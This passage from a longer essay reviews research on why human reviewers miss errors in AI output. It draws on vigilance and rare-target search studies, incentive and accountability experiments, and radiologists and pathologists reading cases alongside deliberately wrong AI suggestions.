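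The radar operators had good training and every reason to care, which suggests that motivation isn't enough. Other changes could still have helped. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved detection, and an employer can provide all three. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people are also worse at detecting targets when items to inspect arrive faster, even if the share of targets stays the same, and a quota on scans per shift sets that speed.

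Reading scans differs from watching a clock, though, because every scan calls for a judgement. In some very complex monitoring tasks, researchers found little or no decline in detection over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. A breast-screening trial that varied the order of cases is a more direct test for hospitals.

Much of the decrement may come from observers becoming less willing to report a target, not from a loss of alertness. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell a target from a non-target, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before she reports a target. In many vigilance experiments, sensitivity stayed about the same and the criterion rose, perhaps because people had learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding conditions, such as faint signals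 in a fast stream.

A higher criterion can be entirely sensible. If a share p of cases contain a target, an observer who wants to minimise her expected losses should report one only when the evidence is at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

times as likely with a target as without. When half of all cases contain a target, the first factor is 1. When one in a hundred does, it is 99. To keep her criterion where it was, a miss would have to become 99 times as costly relative to a false alarm. This is close to the 1/p that made vigilance so expensive in the incentive models, and it comes from a theory of perception.

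### Rare targets

Even without a long watch, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

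Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people were seeing the tools but pressing the wrong key out of habit. They ran a similar search with 20 people, each of whom saw 1,400 displays, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Without that option, people missed 10% of tools when half of the displays had one and 31% when 2% did. With it, they missed 4% and 10%. Most of the extra misses were wrong key presses, but Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that the prevalence effect had disappeared is a little strong, because the miss rate still more than doubled among people who could correct their answers, and ten people per group is too few to rule out a real rise.

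The people in that experiment answered in less than three seconds on average, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explains many missed tumours, and they cited a radiology study in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. But in later studies of harder searches, such as X-ray images of luggage, the effect of rarity persisted despite attempts to slow people down.

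It may also occur in hospitals. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast-screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. Cancer was more common in that session than in ordinary screening, but the later readers also knew they were in an experiment and had no clinic to run, so working conditions could explain some of the difference.

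Many remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of the display they haven't looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. Adding a second reader has had mixed results. Asking people to pick the item that most resembles the target eliminated the effect, but it returned once they had to decide whether that item was a target.

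Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the original Ts. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and not because of the feedback. The benefit was mostly confined to targets that looked like the added ones. This is encouraging for employers who want to plant errors, but a hospital that plants missed nodules may do little to improve the detection of missed fractures.

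An AI system can make many different kinds of mistake, each much rarer than mistakes overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Expectation doesn't fully explain the gap, because players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, but a reviewer of AI output would also have less practice at recognising the rarest mistakes.

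Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a more ordinary explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls, and after a quarter of the displays asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People's minds tended to wander more when targets were rare, and people whose minds had wandered missed more targets. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that it explains the whole effect. They call it a causal factor, but they measured mind wandering without manipulating it, so something else, such as fatigue, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

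Boredom is in one sense a limit of attention, but people can often overcome it when they have a reason to. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* report that reward and motivation shrink the low prevalence effect.

### Whether looking less is a mistake

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, and she should look less often at those that rarely go wrong. She will therefore miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To show that she was complacent, Moray argued, a researcher has to work out how often she should have looked and then show that she looked less often.

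In Skitka's experiment, for example, which lasted 4,000 seconds, a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds before it reset. If all 100 events lasted that long, a student without the aid who glanced at the instruments at a random moment would have found an event about a quarter of the time. With the aid, a glance would have found an unannounced event only 1.5% of the time, or just under 5% if the aid had been as poor as the students believed. A student who glanced every 17 seconds would have missed about 41% of the unannounced events, the same share that the aided students missed. Glancing that often may be reasonable for someone who is busy with a joystick.

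Following the wrong instructions is harder to excuse. The students thought about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, and they could have checked them against a gauge on the same screen. A glance at it can't have taken much effort, though possibly still more than the students thought it was worth.

Other evidence suggests that looking isn't enough to catch failures. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, close to where people were already looking, and people still missed failures. Moray's argument is about how often to look, so it doesn't easily explain this result. A more general version might, because processing what one sees also takes effort.

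Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed such a version in 2013. In their opportunity-cost model, the feeling of mental effort reflects the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. Some mental processes can serve only one task at a time, so concentrating on a gauge means not planning dinner. As a watch goes on and nothing happens, watching the gauge seems less worthwhile, planning dinner seems more so, and staying on task feels harder. On this view, a person whose vigilance declines could continue, and would if the reward were large enough or the alternatives dull enough, because she hasn't run out of mental fuel. People's minds should therefore wander when they search for rare targets.

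The economist Christopher Sims took a different route to a similar conclusion in 2003. In his theory of rational inattention, people can process only so much information, and they choose what to learn according to what it is worth to them. In a common version, each unit of information has a price κ (kappa). Suppose an AI draft is wrong with probability p, approving a wrong draft costs the reviewer L, and rejecting a correct one costs her c. Her best choice is to approve every draft without paying any attention if

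p·e^(L/κ) + (1 − p)·e^(−c/κ) ≤ 1

With c and κ both equal to 1, she gives a draft any attention only if L exceeds about 1.9 when 10% of drafts are wrong, 4.2 when 1% are, and 6.5 when 0.1% are. Inattention is again a choice, but the stakes needed to overcome it rise by only about 2.3 for each tenfold fall in the error rate, whereas in the simplest incentive model they rose tenfold. They rise more slowly here because the theory assumes that confirming something almost certainly true takes very little effort. But a radiologist has to read the scan to confirm that a draft is right, and that takes just as long when the AI is good. For her, the steeper rise is probably closer to the truth.

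### Where the accounts still disagree

If any of these theories is right, the effort cost λ in the acceptance rule is high because of how attention works. Concentrating on one thing means neglecting others, and watching for something that rarely happens is tedious. A defender of the incentive account can accept everything Mackworth and Wolfe found and use it to explain why λ is so large.

The remaining dispute is about φ(s), the probability that a reviewer who puts effort s into checking catches an error. Pay and time can raise s. If φ(s) gets close to 1 at levels of effort that an employer can afford, enough of both would bring misses near zero. If it levels off at, say, 0.8, even the most conscientious reviewer will miss a fifth of the errors, which is the residual miss rate. Experiments in which people have little to gain from accuracy can't settle this. The students in Skitka's and Becker's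 experiments took part for course credit, and Dewis and colleagues paid a flat £12 to everyone who finished.

There is some evidence of a minimum error rate even in very easy searches. People looking for a T among Ls reliably miss 5–10% of targets that are in plain view, according to Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*. But these misses are largely random. Someone who overlooks a T is about as likely as anyone else to find it when the same display is shown again. If a person misses 7% of targets on each look and the looks are independent, they will miss only about 0.5% after two looks. *Errors in visual search* (2024) suggests that only more time and attention may reduce such misses, and employers can pay for more time. People tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly, so a second look helps less with these, although drawing attention to the right spot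 helped somewhat.

A second look at an AI draft may not be independent of the first, because the same draft could mislead the reviewer both times.

Extra time would also achieve less if reviewers were losing the ability to use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this happens to people who oversee AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves. They have to approve one request after another, stop reading the requests closely, and gradually lose the skills needed to spot a mistake. In terms of the model, φ(s) falls over the months, so the same effort catches fewer errors. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how fast such a decline would be. Employers would be the ones to provide several of its proposed remedies, including rotating reviewers and training them to recognise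 fatigue.

Employers also largely control the competing tasks in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. A hospital decides whether a radiologist answers the phone, supervises trainees and works through a queue while she checks drafts. If she misses errors only under that load, the failure is one of attention, but better staffing would still prevent it.

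## Experiments that changed reviewers' pay or accountability

If reviewers approve AI errors because finding them isn't worth the effort, stronger incentives should lead them to find more. Researchers have tested this by telling people that they will have to justify their decisions, and by paying them for right answers. Both can change how readily people accept an AI's answers, sometimes a great deal. They have a smaller and less consistent effect on the accuracy of people's final answers, and many errors still got through in every experiment.

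### Having to justify one's decisions

Psychologists call people accountable if they expect to have to explain their actions to others. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affected students working with an automated aid on a simulated flight, similar to the one Skitka used for NASA. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. The drop in omission errors matters more for the dispute, because Skitka's training had reduced only commission errors. A stronger reason to look evidently prevents some lapses that seem to come from a fixed limit of attention, although the students may have taken the extra attention from another task.

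Two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found no such effect among professional pilots in *Automation bias*. The pilots flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes missed a problem or gave a misleading cue, and making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only when they went back through the results, and a careful person may both check more and feel more accountable.

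Pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling. The same could be true of radiologists and lawyers, who work under the threat of lawsuits and sanctions. If so, experiments on students overstate what demanding more accountability would achieve in a hospital.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only among those who had not been made accountable. Each combination of aid and accountability had about 13 students, so this is weak evidence that accountable students did equally well with either aid.

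Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in earlier accountability experiments the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed for the session, which is enough to make people more compliant. A radiologist who reads scans alone at night has no such observer. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them that someone would interview them afterwards. The prospect of an interview changed how they shared resources, even with no authority figure present, but the game didn't test whether they would catch the partner's errors.

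Wilkins also reviews older research on accountability between people. This research suggests that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be. Professionals often have a good idea who will question them. If a radiologist expects that person to ask why she overruled the AI, accountability could make her accept more of its errors. Most of the experiments were short, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

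### Paying people to do the work themselves

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI and found that higher pay for right answers made them less likely to follow the AI's wrong ones. This gave early support to the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

Holstein and colleagues tested their acceptance rule on 180 people from Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in studies. Each had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. The screen showed the AI's answer and its confidence, and the participant could either accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves by picking from 16 categories.

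The 60 people in the comparison group earned 6p for every right answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3p for a right answer plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve the case. A third group earned 3p for a right answer plus a bonus of 6p for choosing to solve the case, but only when the AI's confidence was low. People in every group could earn at most £1.80, so the groups differed only in what the money rewarded.

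The bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer without solving the case, from 50.5% of the time in the comparison group to 13.0% with the flat bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively. Holstein and colleagues report both changes in accuracy as statistically significant, but each is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too small to detect reliably with 60 people per group.

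Participants may have only pretended to do much of the extra "solving". With the flat bonus, they chose to solve a case and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the comparison group and 31.8% with the targeted bonus. Some of these matches must be honest, since people who solve more cases will agree with the AI more often. But several participants said they had chosen to solve cases where they already agreed with the AI in order to collect the money. An employer who counted only how often reviewers worked without the AI would therefore have overestimated how well the flat bonus worked.

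The targeted bonus worked best on images that people usually classify better than the AI does, where accuracy was 57.3%, against 49.9% in the comparison group. This is the experiment's best evidence for the incentive account, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six, by an ordinary test on the effect size that Holstein and colleagues report. On the images that carried the bonus, accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points higher than in the comparison group.

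People with the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and finished fewer images, averaging 23.6, compared with 25.4 in the comparison group and 26.9 with the flat bonus. Multiplying these averages by accuracy gives roughly 15.4 right answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus, 16.3 in the comparison group and 17.0 with the flat bonus. A hospital that adopted the targeted bonus might get slightly better reports but wait longer for them.

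A bonus tied to low AI confidence also pays reviewers nothing extra to look for errors the AI makes with high confidence, which are probably the most dangerous ones for a reviewer. People in the targeted group accepted the AI's answer 45.2% of the time when it was confident and solving the case earned no bonus, against 10.1% when a bonus was available.

### Paying for right answers when the AI is wrong

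Most employers would rather reward people for being right than for ignoring the AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 450 people a set of reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Of these participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither the money nor the feedback.

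When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with incentives and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without incentives. The group with incentives and feedback also followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Feedback may account for much of the combined effect, because someone who has just learned that the chatbot misled her has a reason to check its next answer even if nobody pays her to. The distinction is important in a hospital, which can raise pay immediately, while a radiologist may not learn for a year that she missed a tumour.

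Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without feedback. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and allowed them to decline to answer. They chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, while others had nothing at stake. In the first, participants could ask for the AI's advice. Those with money at stake did so on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for the others. The second added a reminder of the stakes before every question. The third showed the AI's answer whether or not participants asked for it.

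Stakes improved accuracy in all three experiments, but people with the AI still did much worse than people without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the puzzle experiment, "stakes" means pay and feedback together. The figures without AI in that experiment come from a single puzzle that participants did without a chatbot.

| Experiment | Without AI, no stakes | Without AI, stakes | With wrong AI, no stakes | With wrong AI, stakes |
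|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, advice on request (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 28 | 33 | 10 | 17 |
| Films, with reminders of the stakes (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 28 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Films, advice always displayed (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 27 | 27 | 7 | 14 |
| Puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | 42.4 | 64.2 | 30.7 | 45.5 |

In the film experiments, stakes narrowed the gap between people with and without AI by two, six and seven percentage points, removing at best about a third of it. In the puzzle experiment, the gap grew from 11.7 points to 18.7 because incentives and feedback helped people more when they had no chatbot to mislead them. That increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that incentives shrank the gap.

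The puzzle results can be broken down in the same way as those for the invented hospital. Without incentives, people got 69.3% of the puzzles wrong when the chatbot was wrong. Incentives and feedback cut that by 14.8 points, to 54.5%. With the same incentives but no chatbot, people got 35.8% wrong. The 18.7-point difference represents errors that arose only because a misleading chatbot was available. These aren't all failures of attention, since 20 cents is a weak incentive to be accurate, and some people may have examined the chatbot's answer and believed it.

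False belief probably explains why stakes did so little to get people with AI to say "I don't know". In the two experiments that didn't offer money, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people with AI declined 6% and 3%. When the AI's advice was always on display, stakes raised the share of questions people declined from 1% to 7%, but people without AI who faced the same stakes declined 39%. For a radiologist, declining would mean asking a colleague or ordering another scan instead of signing.

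Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to suspend judgement and not their capacity to do so. They leave open whether larger stakes would help more. The structure of the payments gives a partial answer. If a right answer earns G and a wrong one costs L, then answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above

L/(L + G)

When a correct answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. One experiment also asked people how confident they were, and those who had access to AI and stood to win or lose money averaged about 74 out of 100. Answering made sense at that level of confidence, but only 17% of their answers were correct. They lost about 6 cents a question, and would have lost nothing by declining every question.

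Raising both payments to $10 would leave the threshold at 50%. Larger stakes might persuade people to look the answer up, but otherwise they wouldn't give a confident person any reason to decline. A harsher penalty would, because if a wrong answer cost 30 cents and a right one still earned 10, the threshold would rise to 75%. But people don't follow this logic closely. Those without AI had an average confidence of only 38 under the same stakes and still answered 79% of the questions.

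### Bonuses that made no difference

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment with 2,784 people that the International AI Safety Report describes. Participants checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions. An AI had supposedly taken these from tables in company reports, but the researchers had written them. Everyone earned £1.95, and half of the participants could win another £0.75 by ranking among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

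This incentive was weak. It was worth an average of 7.5p per person, and almost nothing to anyone who doubted she could reach the top tenth. But more effort might not have helped with some of the errors, because someone who has misunderstood a rule can keep checking the table without finding the mistake. People caught 82% of the suggestions that contained a slip such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which figures counted.

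Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Some participants only had to mark it as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct figure. Those who had to type accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, although the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

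The extra typing therefore seems to have made people want stronger evidence before rejecting a suggestion, without making them worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Long watches have a similar effect on people's willingness to report a target. This reluctance would still do harm in a hospital, where overlooking a tumour is usually worse than raising a false alarm. The remedy is simple, since software can make rejecting a finding as easy as accepting it.

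A much larger bonus also did not improve overall accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid people from Prolific by the hour to check facts in sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. One group worked alone, a second had an AI assistant that showed search results and quotations, and a third also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict. The researchers then repeated all three versions with new people, who could double an hour's pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

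On the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was lowest, people who worked alone were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. People who saw search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it. The bonus made no significant difference to the accuracy of either group, or of people who saw the AI's verdict.

On sentences that the AI had misjudged, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% among people who worked alone, so more effort could evidently find some of the errors. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on these sentences than people who worked alone, with or without the bonus. The bonus also seemed to slow people down by about the same amount whichever display they had. They were apparently trying harder, but the extra effort didn't stop a wrong verdict on the screen from lowering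 their accuracy.

Reviewers who look carefully and still approve the error would count against the incentive account, and this result comes close to showing that. The bonus raised effort, s, but barely changed φ(s), the chance of catching an error at that effort. The result is fragile, though, because the improvement among people who worked alone only just reached statistical significance and was one of many comparisons. Extra minutes are also an imperfect measure of effort, since a person may spend them reading the AI's argument instead of looking for evidence against it.

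Changing the display helped more than changing the pay. Without any bonus, people who saw search results and quotations but no verdict were six percentage points more accurate than people who worked alone, and they did no worse on the sentences the AI had misjudged. This advantage had disappeared by a later round, when people from the same pool who worked alone reached 74.1% accuracy, perhaps through practice.

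Payment size can't explain why only some experiments found an effect. The chance to double an hour's pay had almost no effect on the fact-checkers, while 10 cents a question raised the number of right answers about films by between half and double. One difference is that the film and puzzle experiments rewarded each right answer separately. A bonus for reaching a target or rank gives people no extra reason to check if they are confident of winning it or have given up on it.

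Tasks also differ in whether a person can find the error by thinking harder. People can work through a puzzle again or try to remember a film for themselves, but they may not have the knowledge to catch a misapplied reporting rule or an obscure factual mistake. Professionals have more of that knowledge than people recruited online, so the same bonus could improve a radiologist's reviewing more than a crowd worker's. But the radiologist already has strong reasons to be careful, which leaves less for a bonus to add.

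All the pay experiments with AI used small sums and short sessions. The film questions paid a fixed fee of £0.30, and the photograph task lasted five minutes. The sums were too small to show what a strong incentive could do. The short sessions could mislead in either direction, because they included neither the boredom of a long shift nor enough time for an incentive to wear off.

### Payment when errors are rare

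The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than a product a hospital would buy. Beck and colleagues scored their participants on seven suggestions, four of which contained an error. The AI in the fact-checking experiment misjudged about 40% of the 280 sentences, and the one in the film experiments was almost never right. Incentive collapse and the prevalence effect both concern an AI that errs perhaps once in a hundred cases, and these experiments don't show how well payment works at that error rate.

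The closest evidence comes from people searching for rare targets without an AI. In *Homo economicus in visual search* (2009), Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona asked people to find a familiar object in cluttered scenes, and varied how often it appeared and how much people gained by finding it and lost by missing it. People missed the object more often when it was rare, which is the usual prevalence effect, but a larger reward for each target found brought detection back up. A model in which people maximised their expected reward predicted their detection rates well.

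This experiment is close to the test in which the penalty for a miss rises as errors become rarer, and its result favours the incentive account. It suggests that people miss rare targets partly because they are seldom rewarded for looking for them or for reporting them on doubtful evidence.

The reward may work mainly by lowering people's criterion for reporting a target, though, in which case they find more targets only by also raising more false alarms. A false alarm in a laboratory loses the searcher a few points or pennies, but a radiologist who lowered her criterion in the same way would send more healthy patients for biopsies. The searchers also had no AI draft telling them that the scene was empty.

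## Experiments with doctors reading cases alongside a wrong AI

Most participants in the pay experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Other researchers have tested doctors in reader studies, where clinicians interpret a fixed set of old cases outside patient care. In these experiments, the doctors work alongside an AI that is wrong about some of the cases. They have no queue to clear, and no patient can sue them over a missed tumour. If they still accept the AI's errors, those pressures can't be the whole cause of rubber-stamping.

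Doctors in these studies followed the AI when it was wrong, sometimes very often. But in the largest study they also gave too little weight to a good AI, which neither explanation of rubber-stamping predicts.

### Cancers that the AI missed

In the best-known early experiment, Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. The suggestions were simulated, and each was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and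 45.5%.

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones. A fairer comparison is between doctors reading scans with a wrong suggestion and the same doctors reading the same scans without AI.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from England's breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI missed 14 of those cancers. The median share of these 14 that readers found fell from 71% (ten cancers) unaided to 39% (between five and six) with the AI.

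Neither reading had a quota, so a quota didn't cause the fall. As in the invented hospital, the difference of 32 percentage points represents errors that readers made only when the AI was present. All readers did the unaided round first, but the order probably doesn't explain the result, because having already seen the scans should have helped them the second time.

An eye-tracker recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) a second, compared with 0.47 when reading alone. Taib and colleagues, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), conclude that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so missed tumours.

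That may be right, but fixations fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers missed roughly doubled. Such a small fall could explain the extra misses if the lost fixations were the ones that would have landed on the tumour, but an average over the whole scan can't show whether they were. The figures fit equally well with readers who looked straight at a tumour, noticed that the AI hadn't marked it, and dismissed it. More time and better pay might get a reader to search the rest of the scan, but they would do less for one who had already seen the tumour and dismissed it.

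Surprisingly, readers did better with the AI on 14 normal mammograms where it had wrongly marked suspicious regions. Their median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

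With the AI, readers flagged fewer scans from healthy women as well as from women with cancer, as happens when people require stronger evidence before reporting a target. A rough signal-detection calculation suggests that a shift just large enough to explain the change on the 14 normal scans would by itself have cut sensitivity from 71% to about 52%, leaving only 13 points of the 32-point drop to explain. The calculation assumes that readers shifted equally on both sets of scans, and with 14 scans in each it can't be precise. But some of the apparent failure to search may have been a general reluctance to flag scans.

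Gommers and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), also tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Focusing on the areas an AI points to helps a radiologist find a tumour there, but makes her more likely to miss one elsewhere.

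AI companies can't solve the problem just by having the software mark more regions. In Taib's experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds for scans without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, which requires a more accurate AI.

### How much an unmarked scan should reassure a reader

A radiologist may be right to relax a little when a good AI finds nothing. About 0.4% of North American women being screened have cancer, according to Jeremy Wolfe, whose experiments established how often people miss rare targets (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy women's scans. Among 10,000 women, 40 have cancer, and the AI misses four of them and leaves 8,964 healthy women's scans unmarked. An unmarked scan then has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of containing a cancer,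 compared with 1 in 250 for all scans.

The test set, by contrast, contained 14 cancers that the AI had missed and only six healthy women whom it had correctly cleared. If the AI left all 14 missed cancers entirely unmarked, 14 of the 20 unmarked scans showed cancer (70%), compared with 26 of the 40 marked scans (65%). An unmarked scan was therefore, if anything, slightly more likely to show cancer than a marked one. Readers who took a missing mark as reassurance, as they reasonably might in a clinic, were bound to do badly.

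Taib and colleagues had to pack the set with errors because ordinary screening would have supplied too few to study. The fall from 71% to 39% therefore shows what happens once the AI has missed a cancer. It doesn't measure how many cancers a screening programme would lose by adopting the AI, since the programme would also gain the cancers that the AI found and the readers would have missed.

Even for that narrower question, the test set could mislead in either direction. Readers in a clinic expect very few cancers, so the prevalence effect could make the laboratory figure too low. An AI that keeps making mistakes also gives readers a reason to watch it more closely. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that radiologists accustomed to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. The readers in this experiment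 had little previous experience of working with AI, and six weeks didn't give them time to become that accustomed to it.

The doctors in the experiment were under no pressure to hurry, but they also had much less reason to be careful, because no patient would suffer if they missed a cancer. They may have searched less carefully than they would at work, especially after the AI had apparently searched for them.

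### Giving up a correct answer

Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and his colleagues tried to distinguish doctors who never form their own view from those who form one and then abandon it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports their 2026 experiment. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the suggestion and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers secretly moved the AI's suggestion by one category in 30% of cases.

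When the radiologists saw the altered suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). In another 180 cases, they gave their own reading before seeing the AI's, and in 61 of these (33.9%) they then switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

The 33.9% is the more informative figure, because effort explains it poorly. A radiologist who has already searched and read the scan has put in most of the effort λ, so accepting the AI's answer saves her little except a second look. She mostly has to judge how far to trust her own reading when a usually accurate system disagrees with it. The choice between adjacent categories can be close, and deferring to such a system in those cases isn't foolish. The AI's advice was evidently useful when it was unaltered, since accuracy on those cases rose from 86.2% when the radiologists worked alone to 90.1% with suggestions and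 heatmaps.

Hospitals often hear that doctors should decide before they see the AI's answer. In this experiment, deciding first was associated with only four fewer errors in 180 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pesapane still recommends it in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* as the easiest protection available against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. His own figures give that advice little support, at least for ratings that are wrong by one step. It might work better against omissions, because a radiologist who has searched the whole scan herself may already have found a tumour that the draft report leaves out.

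The heatmaps apparently helped more. With them, the radiologists followed altered suggestions in 17.8% of cases when they saw the AI's answer first and 17.2% when they saw it second, about half the earlier rates. The improvement is less certain because the radiologists were reading the same scans for the third time and may have learned by then that the AI was fallible. The adjusted analysis also shows a smaller improvement for cases where the AI's answer came first, with an odds ratio of 0.56 that would lower 36.1% to about 24% instead of 17.8%. Pesapane himself cautions trainees that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

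If the heatmap effect is real, it is evidence against the view that the mind's limits are fixed. The radiologists had the same scans, pay and wrong suggestions, yet a different display may have prevented many of their errors. If so, an employer could reduce such failures of attention or judgement by buying better software rather than by hiring more staff.

Experience helped here, as it had in Dratsch's experiment. The least experienced radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 41.7% of AI-first cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. But each group had only two people, and the difference was seven cases out of 60.

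### A ten-second limit

Unlike these experiments, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied how much time the doctors had. Its 28 participants all worked with pathology samples; 25 were pathologists, and most had over 15 years' experience. Each looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Doctors need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

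The participants estimated all 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

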